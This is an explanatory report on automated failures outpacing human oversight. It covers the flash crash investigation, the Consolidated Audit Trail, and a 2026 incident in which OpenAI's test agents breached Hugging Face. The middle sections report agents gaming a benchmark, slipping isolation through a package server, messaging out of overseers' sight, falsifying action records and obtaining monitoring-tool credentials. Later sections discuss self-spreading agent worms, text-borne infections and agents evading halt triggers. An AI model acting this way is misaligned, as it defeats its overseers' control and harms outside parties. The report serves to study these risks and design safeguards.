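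The main question was why buyers had disappeared. To answer it, SEC economists needed the full order books for thousands of stocks, including the orders waiting behind the best bid and ask. According to the SEC's order for the new database, published in the Federal Register (2012), some exchanges could supply their order books but others could not, so staff tried to rebuild the missing ones from several sets of records. They could not reliably remove duplicate orders or put events from different sources in the right sequence, and the reconstructed books were too inaccurate to use.

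Finding out who had traded was also slow. Exchange records usually identified the broker but not the customer. To get customers' names, the SEC relied on "electronic blue sheets", a system for requesting trading records from brokers. Blue sheets covered only completed trades and usually gave the date but not the time. The same customer could appear under different names at different brokers. Reconstructing one day's trading in one stock could take hundreds of requests, and a broker might need days or weeks to answer each.

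FINRA had a more detailed system for tracking orders, but it left out activity on the exchanges. The system rejected almost 425,000 reports a day for errors, and FINRA typically waited five business days before using the data to look for misconduct across firms. If one broker reported sending an order to a second broker that had no record of it, neither firm corrected the mismatch.

The futures side was simpler because all E-mini trading took place on one exchange, whose records identified the accounts on both sides of every trade. This helps explain why the official report is so detailed about the E-mini. But those records were confidential, so most outside researchers could not check the findings.

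### Acting before the explanation is ready

A failure can happen again before anyone understands it. Stuxnet attacked repeatedly while engineers at Natanz replaced broken centrifuges without removing the cause. American stock markets opened the morning after the flash crash under essentially the same rules as the day before. The SEC argued similarly in its 2012 order that reconstructing events faster would let regulators start considering a response sooner.

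Acting on an incomplete explanation is also risky. The first patch for the Morris worm blocked only one of its routes of entry, so the worm reinfected patched machines. A trading rule based on the wrong cause could leave the real cause in place, and the rule would be harder to replace than a patch.

An official report may not settle the cause, so waiting for one doesn't remove this risk. The staff's final report on the flash crash blamed a large automated sale, but more than four years later prosecutors accused Navinder Sarao of helping to cause the crash. The official investigation of the 2014 Treasury event took nearly twice as long as the flash crash investigation and found no single cause.

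Regulators can fix some problems without a full explanation. By 18 May 2010 they were proposing coordinated trading pauses for individual shares. The exchanges introduced these in June, more than three months before the final report.

This worked because the case for the pauses didn't depend on who had started the crash. It was already clear that shares had sold for a cent, and the preliminary report had suggested that slowing trading on one exchange sent orders to others. The exchanges later replaced the pauses with price bands, but the weakness that the bands fixed could be seen without a longer investigation.

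Regulators need a better understanding of the cause to write a rule against large automated sales or certain kinds of high-frequency trading. Their joint advisory committee published its recommendations in February 2011, more than nine months after the crash, and researchers argued about the cause for years after that.

### Building the Consolidated Audit Trail

The Consolidated Audit Trail is a database of orders and trades in American shares and options. The SEC proposed it on 26 May 2010, 20 days after the flash crash, so the idea probably predated the crash. But the failed attempt to rebuild the order books became one of the best arguments for it.

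The original proposal would have required exchanges and brokers to report in real time, and the SEC estimated that creating the system would cost about $4 billion. The final rule, adopted in July 2012, dropped real-time reporting. The SEC's *Rule 613 (Consolidated Audit Trail)* (2017) instead requires much of the data by 8 a.m. on the next trading day. The CAT can therefore speed up an investigation, but its data arrives too late to help anyone intervene in a crash that lasts minutes.

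The SEC ordered the exchanges and FINRA to design and run the system together. They had 270 days to submit a plan but took more than two years, then replaced it with a new plan five months later. The SEC approved the new plan in November 2016. In January 2017 the exchanges and FINRA chose Thesys Technologies to build the database, and in February 2019 they replaced Thesys with FINRA.

Brokers joined the consolidated audit trail in stages from 2020. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), the exchanges and FINRA told the SEC on 15 July 2024 that the system was complete, twelve years after the SEC had ordered it and more than fourteen years after the flash crash. The flash events of 2014 and August 2015 occurred before then.

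### What the database can and cannot do

The CAT tracks an order from when a broker receives or creates it, through any changes and transfers between firms, until it is filled or cancelled. Each firm that handles the order gives it an identifier, and the database links these identifiers into one chain. Firms must also synchronise their clocks and record the time of each event to the millisecond or better. These features address the two problems that the SEC's staff could not solve in 2010: duplicate orders and uncertainty about the sequence of events.

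Regulators can also use an anonymous customer number to follow one customer's trading through several brokers. According to CNA's *Wall Street regulator proposes to take control of market surveillance tool*, the SEC has cited CAT data in prosecuting an alleged $47 million front-running scheme (trading ahead of another investor's order). The SEC says no other source gives regulators order-level information across all these markets.

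If the flash crash happened again, the CAT should make investigating the share trading much faster. But the crash began in the E-mini, and the CAT doesn't cover futures because they are outside the SEC's jurisdiction. Investigators would still have to match the CAT's records with those of the futures exchange. The CAT also doesn't cover Treasuries or currencies, so it would have done little to explain the events of 2014 and 2016. It can't show why a program sent an order, because it records what firms did and not the code or reasoning behind it.

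### The dispute over cost and privacy

In 2016 the SEC estimated that running the CAT would cost about $55.8 million a year, but the first budget for 2025 was more than $248 million. One reason is that trading activity grew much faster than expected. The 2016 plan assumed about 14.6 trillion records a year, but the database took in 154 trillion events in 2024. If records and events are roughly comparable, as the SEC's comparison implies, the volume rose more than tenfold while the cost rose less than fivefold, so each record probably costs less than planned.

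Exchanges and brokers have fought over who should pay for the consolidated audit trail (CAT). A federal appeals court threw out the SEC's 2023 funding order in July 2025, according to Mondaq's *The CAT’s Ninth Life*. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, was among the challengers. Exchanges often pass the cost on to brokers, according to Accounting Today's *SEC weighs direct funding of consolidated audit trail*. The SEC approved a revised funding model on 16 March 2026, and opponents had returned to court by 24 March.

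On 27 March 2026 the SEC also approved cost cuts to the database, including keeping data for less time and processing less of it, according to XBRL International's *SEC pushes ahead with cost reductions to consolidated audit trail* (2026). The budget for 2026 was about $156 million, still nearly three times the original estimate.

Critics also objected to a government-ordered database of investors' personal details. The SEC had already stopped requiring social security numbers in 2020. In February 2025 it also stopped requiring Americans' names, addresses and birth years, explaining in *Exemption From The Requirement To Report Certain Personally Identifiable Information* (2025) that hackers could use these details to impersonate customers. It made the change permanent in January 2026 and extended it to foreign customers and companies.

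This change brings back part of the old delay. Regulators can still see that one anonymous customer sent a suspicious series of orders, but they have to ask brokers who it was, often through the same blue-sheet system that was too slow in 2010. This may matter little for reconstructing a crash, because investigators can work out the sequence of events first and request only the names they need. It matters more if they want to interview the traders involved.

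In April 2026 the SEC asked for comments on almost every aspect of the CAT, including whether it was still necessary. In June the exchanges told the SEC that there was "no realistic fallback" (Corso, 2026, *SEC Urged To Adopt CAT To Fix Market Surveillance Tool*). In *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, SIFMA, a trade body for brokers, called on the SEC to pay for the system out of its own budget.

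On 20 November 2026, the SEC proposed to do roughly that. It would take control of the CAT from the 29 exchanges and associations that own it, and pay for it with money from Congress. Exchanges and brokers would keep reporting substantially the same data. National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in* notes that the industry would probably still bear the cost, because the SEC recovers its budget through fees on the exchanges, which are likely to pass them on. Project 2025, a conservative policy programme to which the SEC's current chair, Paul Atkins, contributed, went further and called for abolishing the CAT. Comments on the SEC's proposal are due by 25 January 2027, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026).

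## Have AI agents already acted faster than their overseers could respond?

AI agents have already done damage before their overseers responded, but in the best-documented case the overseers had weeks of warning. An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by running commands and using software tools, often for hours without human input. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI staff had investigated an alert about similar behaviour on 27 June and let the test continue. OpenAI learned of its role in the break-in on 20 July, nine days after it began.

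### The breach of Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI had tried to isolate them from one another and from the internet, but they used a shared server that supplied software packages to leave one another messages and reach the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of work at OpenAI's offices for METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups. The investigators found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

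Many of the test's tasks were probably impossible. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks the agents mentioned in their messages were among them. Agents therefore looked for ways to cheat. Hugging Face believes they were trying to steal the answers, but Wijk and colleagues think they were mainly looking for clues about how the test was scored.

The table follows OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, except for the 13 July cut-off, which comes from a blog post by Dubach.

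| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the package server |
| 27 June | A monitoring alert leads staff to the agents' activity, and the test continues |
| 5 July | OpenAI takes the server offline after an outage |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face server reveals secret credentials to the agents |
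| 11 July, 16:07 | Agents run their first command on Hugging Face's servers |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts off the agents' access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A new alert reaches OpenAI's staff |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI's staff begin stopping the test |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the breach |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's later reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July. A team of people could match the average pace of one action every 22 seconds for a while, but the agents kept going for four and a half days, including a weekend. Once they could run commands on one of Hugging Face's servers, they took less than 13 hours to get administrator-level access to several groups of machines.

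The last recorded action came almost 58 hours after the first credentials leaked. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on a Thursday, places the detection "earlier this week", so the company probably noticed the breach on Monday 13 July or shortly before. It has since changed its alerting so that serious alerts reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week. Such an alert on Saturday afternoon might have prevented much of the breach.

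The harm was limited. The agents copied private source code and many credentials, but Hugging Face found that they had accessed no customer content except five datasets apparently connected to the test. It found no tampering with public models or software.

The attack faded only partly because of Hugging Face's response. Activity on the agents' message board peaked on 11 July, and many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, before the company cut off access. Wijk and colleagues do not know why so many ended at once. Other agents carried on, and some downloaded Hugging Face's source code early on 13 July.

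### What OpenAI noticed beforehand

OpenAI had several chances to stop this behaviour. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and getting forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool detected agents scanning the internal network. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the package server to communicate and to reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

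A week later, the agents' heavy use of the server made it unavailable. Staff then found that someone had gained administrator control of the server and installed unauthorised programs. They rebuilt it, closed the routes they knew about and resumed testing. Agents found another way onto the internet about 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand its significance.

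Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI missed or failed to act on early warnings. The company accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a faster response. Hindsight makes them look clearer, but this was a better warning than Knight Capital's unread emails because staff had investigated the activity and identified its source.

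Stopping the June run alone might not have prevented the breach, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from later runs. OpenAI also found that its research model had learned some of this behaviour during training, which had rewarded agents for getting around restrictions. To prevent the breach, the company would probably have had to keep all such tests suspended until it understood what the agents were doing.

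Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. OpenAI linked its agents to the breach on 20 July, when its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored online. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, notes that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

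### More like Slammer or Stuxnet?

For Hugging Face, the breach was closer to Slammer, because the agents did most of their damage before the company responded. But people had only minutes to react to Slammer, while Hugging Face had most of a weekend, so faster alerts could have helped even without any automatic defence.

For OpenAI, the breach was closer to Stuxnet, because the agents misused its systems for weeks while the people with authority to stop them did not understand what was happening. The main difference is that the engineers at Natanz saw false readings, whereas OpenAI's monitoring detected real activity, but its staff misjudged how serious it was and could have prevented more with the information they had.

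However, OpenAI might not always have accurate information. Agents in the July test experimented with falsifying records of their actions, so that a record would show a different command from the one they had run. Wijk and colleagues found successful falsifications in about 7 percent of the transcripts they checked, all small in scale and easy to spot. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it found altered the logs that its monitors see. But on 19 July, agents obtained credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, which might have let them interfere with its alerts.

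Schneier compares the breach to the Morris worm, another experiment that escaped. Morris knew within hours that his program was out of control, and he tried to send a warning that night. OpenAI took nine days to learn that its agents had broken into another company, and it first heard about the breach from the victim.

Other incidents also took weeks or months to come to light. On 30 July Anthropic, another AI developer, disclosed three breaches by its models, dating back to April. OpenAI learned only in August that its agents had accessed a Medicare portal on 18 June. Anthropic may have known about its breaches before it disclosed them, but delays this long suggest poor detection or slow reporting more than events too fast for people to follow.

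Researchers have also built worms driven by AI agents, which can work out a different attack for each machine instead of relying on one fixed flaw. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes one that spread to about 62 percent of an isolated 33-machine network within a week. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes another that copied itself along a chain of four cloud machines on three continents in under three hours. Both teams chose targets with known weaknesses, and the second team's targets had no defences. These results show that such worms can work, but not how fast they would spread through real networks, where machines differ and people respond.

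### Ten days to find every copy

OpenAI's staff began stopping the test five and a half hours after the alert on 19 July. That was fast for a security team, but in that time the agents read 956 stored secrets and took full control of one of the company's machines.

OpenAI ordered the halts itself, in stages. It blocked the test completely on 20 July and cut most of the research environment's access to the internet. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work involving the family of research models behind most of the attack, and had locked away the model files. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model and its derivatives. On 29 July, ten days after the alert, it found and shut down another version from the same family that was still running.

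OpenAI had to find many runs and several versions of a model, so a decision to stop "the model" did not immediately stop every copy. Knight Capital's staff had similar trouble in 2012, when they could not tell which program was sending the orders. OpenAI is now building tools to halt tests across the whole company, and to end them automatically if on-call staff do not answer an alert.

OpenAI also says that its current monitoring system, which checks the reasoning a model writes out as it works, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The claim is plausible because the agents often wrote openly about cheating, but OpenAI made it when it already knew what to look for. The system's usefulness also depends on how many false alarms it produces and on whether staff would stop a test when alerted, which they did not do in June.

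### Using AI to investigate AI

Hugging Face used AI to analyse the attack and says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked requests containing real attack commands. Staff then ran an openly available model on their own machines.

OpenAI and the outside investigators published their reports 44 days after Hugging Face cut off the agents. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, and could not read them all. They relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze them, a model that also ran about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. The analysis agents made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time. The investigators also noticed that these agents tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying, and could not rule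 out that some of the analysis was deliberately misleading.

The two companies' timelines still differ in places. According to Dubach's summary of Hugging Face's reconstruction, the agents were running commands with full control of an outside computer at 04:01 on 9 July. OpenAI puts their first commands there at 08:30. The difference does not change the overall account, but it shows that the order of events is hard to establish even with detailed logs.

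### AI agents in trading

AI agents could also disrupt markets if a single shock led many of them to sell at once, since many use the same few models and read the same news. According to *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026), ordinary investors can now let agents trade for them, and the brokerage Robinhood reported more than 150,000 such accounts by September 2026. The paper also notes that the Bank of England warned in mid-2026 that autonomous agents could trigger a market meltdown.

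Automated systems can act faster than their overseers can respond even without modern AI. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, point to August 2007, when one or more large investment funds that traded by mathematical rules had to sell quickly. The sales moved prices against other funds with similar holdings, and losses spread between firms that had no formal connection.

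Language models may make such similarity more common. Wang and Saxena cite a study of a prediction market in which ten AI forecasters were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones, because they made similar mistakes. A market with thousands of such agents may therefore be much less varied than it seems.

Wang and Saxena tested three models with a false headline about a company whose shares they held. All three sold every share, and they did the same when given the fake press release that cut the market value of Emulex, a technology company, by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes in 2000. The researchers then put 400 agents that made the same decisions into a simulated market. One false headline caused a crash in every run, because the agents sold their whole holdings at nearly the same time.

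The agents could also worsen a crash they had not started. In a simulated fall about the size of the 2010 flash crash, 400 agents that sold when prices dropped deepened the loss from 9.2 to 17.3 percent. Limit up-limit down, the US system of price bands and trading pauses for individual stocks, did not pause trading in any of the 300 runs with a false headline. Two other safeguards removed both effects. One froze orders without waiting for the language model to respond, and the other enforced loss limits that the model could not override.

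These results show how a crash could happen, but they don't show how likely one is, because real investors use different models, hold different shares and give their agents different instructions. Wang and Saxena also reviewed 15 academic designs for trading agents and found that none described a halt that worked without the model. But none of the seven designs with published code could place real orders, so companies that build products from them may add controls.

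Other research has found that trading agents can make markets more or less stable. Aldridge and Krawciw describe studies of programs that learn to trade by trial and error. In one, the programs learned to keep their profits high without communicating with each other, and this reduced liquidity. In another, they either steadied prices or contributed to a bubble, depending on market conditions.

No investigation appears to have reliably attributed a real flash event to AI agents. This is only weak evidence that agents have not contributed to one, because causes are hard to establish even for older programs. The Consolidated Audit Trail would only partly help investigators establish a cause, because it does not record why a program sold.

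## How far do these precedents apply to an AI catastrophe?

The worms and trading crashes support only part of the case for fearing a sudden AI disaster. They show that automated damage can outrun people, but not that AI could do damage on a far larger scale, and they leave open whether people would get a useful warning first. The argument usually has these steps:

1. Automated systems can do damage faster than people can respond.
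2. When that happens, only safeguards installed beforehand can act in time.
3. Advanced AI could do far greater damage at that speed.
4. There may therefore be no usable interval between the first warning and a catastrophe.

The Slammer worm alone is enough to show that a failure can outpace human oversight. Only safeguards prepared in advance can stop failures that last minutes. This is less true of slower failures, since Marcus Hutchins halted most of WannaCry's damage with a measure nobody had planned.

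The claim that an AI failure could do greater damage needs separate support. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* gives several million deaths, or severe disruption of the global order, as examples of catastrophic harm. The 2010 flash crash wiped about $1 trillion off share prices, but most of that came back the same afternoon. People who expect worse from AI base this on what they think future systems will be able to do, not on the events of 2003 or 2010.

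### What writers take from the flash crash

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom drew two lessons from the 2010 flash crash. One is that a program can cause a disaster by following a sensible instruction after the assumption behind it has stopped being true, as Waddell & Reed's program did when it kept selling in proportion to volume. The other is that automation helped end the crash as well as cause it, because the exchange paused trading automatically. Bostrom thinks superintelligent machines will also need automatic safety measures that people install in advance.

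This fits the evidence from the E-mini well, though the pause may not have caused the whole recovery. But the exchange understood the cascades it was guarding against, whereas nobody has comparable experience of how a superintelligent system would fail.

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who studies military technology, worries about a "flash war". In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he asked whether automated weapons could interact so fast that a conflict escalates before people can control it. He pointed out in Foreign Policy (2018) that regulators can use circuit breakers to stop trading in a share, but that battlefields have no equivalent. An article from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law applies the same comparison to software that advises commanders, and suggests adapting circuit breakers for it.

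Hammond and colleagues are more concerned with how ordinary agents affect one another. Errors that are tolerable in one system can compound across a network, and systems that keep adapting to each other can produce feedback loops. They also suggest that people might give up control voluntarily, because agents that act and adapt on their own will have a competitive advantage over agents that wait for a person.

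*Dimensional Characterization* uses the 2010 flash crash as a precedent for gradual loss of control, in which small disruptions weaken a system until an event triggers a catastrophe. It draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that when a system is complex and its parts quickly affect one another, minor failures will sometimes combine disastrously even if every part works as intended. Min and Borch, who study automated markets, revisit the debate over whether organisations can prevent such accidents. They acknowledge that flash crashes since 2010 have been smaller, but think these have been frequent enough to make another one a constant danger.

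For a sudden loss of control, in which a single very capable AI takes over, *Dimensional Characterization* uses a different precedent, the Chilean coup of September 1973. President Salvador Allende's coalition had won 44 percent of the vote six months earlier, but could do little once the military turned on it. Unlike the flash crash, the coup was planned, in secret, by officers who meant to take power.

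That distinction limits what the trading cases can show. They resemble accidents among many programs with narrow tasks much more than a deliberate takeover. They are also an imperfect match for gradual loss of control. In the paper's scenario, AI displaces workers until people can no longer afford basic necessities, which could happen without any sudden event.

### Was the damage too small to count?

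One objection to these precedents is that people recovered from all of these failures. Share prices rebounded, administrators cleaned infected computers, and the companies that NotPetya hit are still in business.

The markets and companies hit by these failures recovered using things the failures had not damaged. In the 2010 flash crash, buyers still had money and reasonably good information about what shares were worth. After the NotPetya attack, Maersk had one surviving backup. An AI failure that took out communications, power and payments together would leave people with less to rebuild from.

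Some damage is also hard to undo even when everything else works. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for Australia's AI Safety Institute, that a company cannot by itself cancel a deal its agent has made with another company. It has to negotiate or go to court, which takes far longer than the agent took to agree. The same is true of confidential data that an agent has passed on. Agents could plausibly do lasting harm quickly in these ways, but a bad contract is far less serious than a catastrophe.

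AI Impacts lists two related objections to the argument from speed. The first is that the burden of proof should be high for an event as rare as the destruction of humanity. The second is that the argument seems to apply to many technologies, so it may not pick out the dangerous ones. Electronic trading and the internet both made events much faster, and their worst failures so far have been expensive but survivable. Someone who thinks AI is different therefore has to give a reason beyond speed, perhaps that AI can do a much wider range of things.

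### Did people really have no warning?

How long people had to respond depends on what counts as the warning. For Slammer, they had about ten minutes from the first infections, but six months from the release of Microsoft's patch. OpenAI's staff had an alert two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face.

A failure can therefore be very fast without being a surprise. The conclusion that people may have no usable warning time before an AI catastrophe needs another premise, either that no smaller failure will reveal the danger first or that AI will advance too quickly for people to act on what they learn. Joe Carlsmith's worry that warning shots may come too late to act on is a version of the second. The speed of worms and trading programs is not evidence for either premise.

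The historical record is not very reassuring, though, because people often wasted the time they had. Administrators left the patch uninstalled, and OpenAI let its test continue. Many possible warnings, such as the mini flash crashes, were also too common or too vague to act on.

According to AI Impacts, AI will probably speed up the detection of risks and the response to them, as well as the risks themselves. Hugging Face, for example, used AI to help analyze its breach. But after the analysis, somebody may still have to approve a fix, test it and install it on other people's machines, and CrowdStrike's faulty update showed the danger of rushing those steps.

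AI Impacts also questions whether deliberate steering matters much to the survival of civilisation. The flash crash gives this doubt some support, since nobody directed the recovery. But people had designed the pause that began the recovery, so they had some control in advance.

### What if the program fights back?

Neither Slammer nor WannaCry could change its behaviour when someone found a way to stop it. An AI might be able to, and this serious difference makes AI look more dangerous than the worms.

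Defenders had a much harder time when people kept updating the program, as Conficker's creators did. AI agents may be able to adapt without their creators' help. OpenAI's agents found a new way onto the internet after staff had closed the known routes.

Reid and colleagues describe an infection that spreads between agents as text, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an agent reads, including an instruction to pass them on. An infected agent might also reword the instructions each time it passes them on, as some computer viruses alter their own code. The content filters in *Internet Quarantine* would struggle to catch them, because no part of the text would have to stay the same.

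An AI agent that has to work out each step is harder to block than a worm like Slammer, but it is slower, which gives defenders longer to notice it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face acted far more slowly than Slammer. Defenders may not keep this advantage, since models could become faster, and an agent could write a simple worm and release it. No known failure has combined Slammer's speed with an agent's ability to change tactics.

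### The missing cases

A list of past failures can include only those that someone survived and noticed. If a technology had already destroyed humanity, nobody would be left to cite it, so the absence of such a case is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

Survivorship bias matters little for the older cases. Hardly anyone thinks a worm in 2003 could have killed everybody, so it is unlikely that the record looks mild only because we happened to survive. The bias would matter more for systems that could plausibly cause human extinction, because any survivors would see a long run without a disaster.

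Unnoticed failures, as Stuxnet was for years, are a more practical problem. These omissions make the record look too favourable.

But it also omits many successes. Brokers' automatic checks reject mistaken orders, and administrators remove infected machines, without anyone writing a report. A collection of famous disasters can therefore make automated systems seem harder to control than they usually are. The two biases work in opposite directions, and nobody has good enough data to tell which is larger.

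### Five conditions for a circuit breaker

If people cannot react in time, the obvious remedy is to copy the stock market and install an automatic halt. Market breakers have a mixed record at calming prices, but exchanges can reliably stop trading. They can do so because of features that other systems may lack. A workable breaker needs:

- a measurable trigger, meaning a quantity that reliably changes before the damage becomes too great
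- a point of control, from which someone can stop the whole activity
- a safe paused state, so that stopping does not itself cause serious harm
- reversible harm, because some damage will happen before the breaker acts
- no party able to evade the halt

The table gives a rough judgement of how well each system meets these conditions.

| Condition | Stock market | Worm like Slammer | AI agents run by one company | AI agents on the open internet |
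|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable trigger | Yes, the price | Yes, the traffic | Partly | Rarely |
| Point of control | Yes, the exchanges | No | Yes, if it can find every copy | No |
| Safe paused state | Yes | Depends on what gets blocked | Depends on the task | Depends on the task |
| Reversible harm | Mostly | Mostly | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| No way to evade it | Mostly | No | Uncertain | No |

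An automatic alarm for a market crash can monitor share prices, which exchanges already record, but AI agents have no equivalent measure. Reid and colleagues give an example from the AI Village, a project in which agents have their own computers and share a group chat. In 2025 one agent invented a list of 93 contacts, and another created an empty file with the list's name. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four of them spent four days searching for it, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real. An automatic alarm would have had little to detect, because searching for a file looks much the same whether or not the file exists.

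*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) argues that individually safe agents can form an unsafe group, and that their coordination may look like harmless conversation even to someone who can read every message. If so, collecting more data would not always produce a better trigger.

A company that runs its own agents has a point of control, at least in principle. OpenAI still needed ten days to find every running version of the models it wanted to stop. An agent may also start other agents, which can keep running after someone shuts down the first. Reid and colleagues recommend that a shutdown signal pass automatically to every agent further down the chain. They also suggest giving agents a limited lifespan, so that any agent the signal misses will eventually stop.

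Stopping a stock market is safe because markets close every night anyway, and stopping a laboratory test is usually safe too. An AI agent halfway through transferring hospital records, or balancing supply and demand on a power grid, might do more harm by stopping than by continuing. Someone would have to design a safe way for it to hand over its work.

Harm from AI agents ranges from wasted time, which is easy to tolerate, to data theft, which can't be undone. A circuit breaker is much less useful if the first harmful action is also the worst. An agent could cause a catastrophe by releasing a dangerous pathogen once, so the safeguard would have to prevent the release rather than interrupt a series of actions.

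Even in markets, traders have evaded halts by moving orders from a paused exchange to an open one. An AI agent might also learn what threshold triggers a halt and stay just below it. Reid and colleagues therefore want to keep some triggers secret, whereas stock exchanges publish theirs. Secrecy would make it harder to rush trades through just before a halt, which is the concern behind the magnet effect. But agents could infer the triggers from repeated halts, and honest users couldn't plan for the halts.

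A flash war would meet almost none of these conditions. There is no exchange that can halt both armies, deaths are irreversible, and an army that pauses alone is exposed to an enemy that doesn't. According to a summary of Luisa Rodriguez's interview with Scharre, he considers a ban on autonomous weapons unlikely and circuit breakers vital. Each side could limit its own weapons, for example by making them wait for a person after a certain number of shots. But to stop a whole conflict, both sides would have to agree on the limits in advance and trust each other to keep them.

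### A market built for agents

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes building an environment that meets more of the conditions. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, think human-level general AI might first emerge from many specialised agents working together. They want such agents to trade services inside a controlled market, separate from the open internet and the real financial system. Every agent would have an identity tied to a legal owner, and might have to deposit money that it would lose if it behaved maliciously.

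The proposed circuit breakers would respond to signs such as a rapid rise in transactions between agents, one group taking an unusual share of resources, or agents creating new tools unusually fast. The first response might be to charge a group more for each transaction or limit its requests. In the worst case, the system would pause all non-essential activity. It would resume full operation once someone had classified the anomaly and, if necessary, contained it.

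This would create a point of control that the internet lacks. But the market is useful only if its agents can affect the outside world, and every channel for doing so is also a possible way out. Tomašev and colleagues call this the leakage problem. They suggest having people verify consequential actions, but acknowledge that a very capable system could overwhelm or manipulate those people. They also suggest that some automated overseers may need the power to stop agents at superhuman speed. That would avoid the delay of human review, but somebody would still have to prevent the overseers from halting everything by mistake.

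The rule for resuming is also hard to follow. The futures exchange reopened the E-mini months before regulators could explain the crash. An agent market could stay closed for months if it waited for a full explanation, but restarting after only a rough classification could leave the fault in place.

Tomašev and colleagues make breakers part of a four-layer defense, ranging from market rules to government regulation, and hope that the layers will fail for different reasons. If three safeguards each miss one failure in ten and their errors are independent, only one failure in a thousand will get past all three, but if they always miss the same failures, one in ten will still get through. Safeguards that use similar AI models to judge agents could easily miss the same failures.

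Companies would also need a reason to join. Safety checks take time and computing power, so agents without them could be cheaper. Under the proposal, safety certificates would let careful agents charge more if customers valued the certificates. According to the proposal, people would also need to build and test several designs first, starting with narrow uses. The components are reasonable, but the proposal does not yet show that they work together.

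### Slowing agents down

Reid and colleagues start from the systems companies are deploying now. Their recommendations depend on whether one organisation runs all the agents, several organisations agree on common rules, or agents meet on the open internet with nobody in charge.

Within one organisation, they suggest limiting how much work each human reviewer has to check. If agents produce more than the reviewers can handle, the system should slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers. The length of the review queue is a promising trigger because a manager can measure it without understanding what the agents are doing. But tired reviewers can keep the queue short by approving everything, so Reid and colleagues recommend adding known errors to test whether reviewers catch them.

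Where several organisations share rules, the report recommends mandatory delays between an agent's decision and its effect on the market. These delays slow the failure, which gives people more time to respond. If a problem doubles every minute and people need ten minutes to stop it, it will grow by a factor of 2^10, or 1,024, before they do. If delays stretch each doubling to ten minutes, it will only double in that time.

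Delays may not prevent every kind of instability. In one of the report's examples, thousands of shopping agents switch to the cheapest supplier at once. The supplier responds to the surge by raising its price, so they all move to the next one. If every agent waits the same ten minutes, they may still move together, but more slowly and using older prices. Giving agents different delays would probably help more.

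The report finds no operator that could stop a failure spreading through shared services on the open internet. A halt would have to work across several platforms, and their operators would have to agree on which changes to reverse. Nobody has brought those operators together to arrange this. A company can still limit how fast its own agents act and how much they spend, but this reduces only its own contribution to a wider failure.

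### Does anyone have to build a stop button?

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets rules for systems it classes as high-risk, such as some used in hiring or critical infrastructure. Once those rules take effect, the people overseeing such a system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe state. California's legislature passed a bill in 2024, SB 1047, that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down fully, but the governor vetoed it.

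The European rule addresses the need for a safe paused state, which many proposals neglect. But it relies on a person to press the button, so it would not help with a failure that is over in seconds. It also applies to one system at a time, while the failures that worry Hammond and colleagues arise from interactions between systems. The Act does not cover AI used exclusively for military purposes, so it would not apply to the weapons in a flash war.

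A company that can stop other people's agents may also hesitate to do so. Halting a shared service could interrupt thousands of businesses, some of which might sue. Reid and colleagues find the operator's legal protection unclear. Stock exchanges do not face this uncertainty when prices reach a threshold, because regulators have approved the halt in advance.
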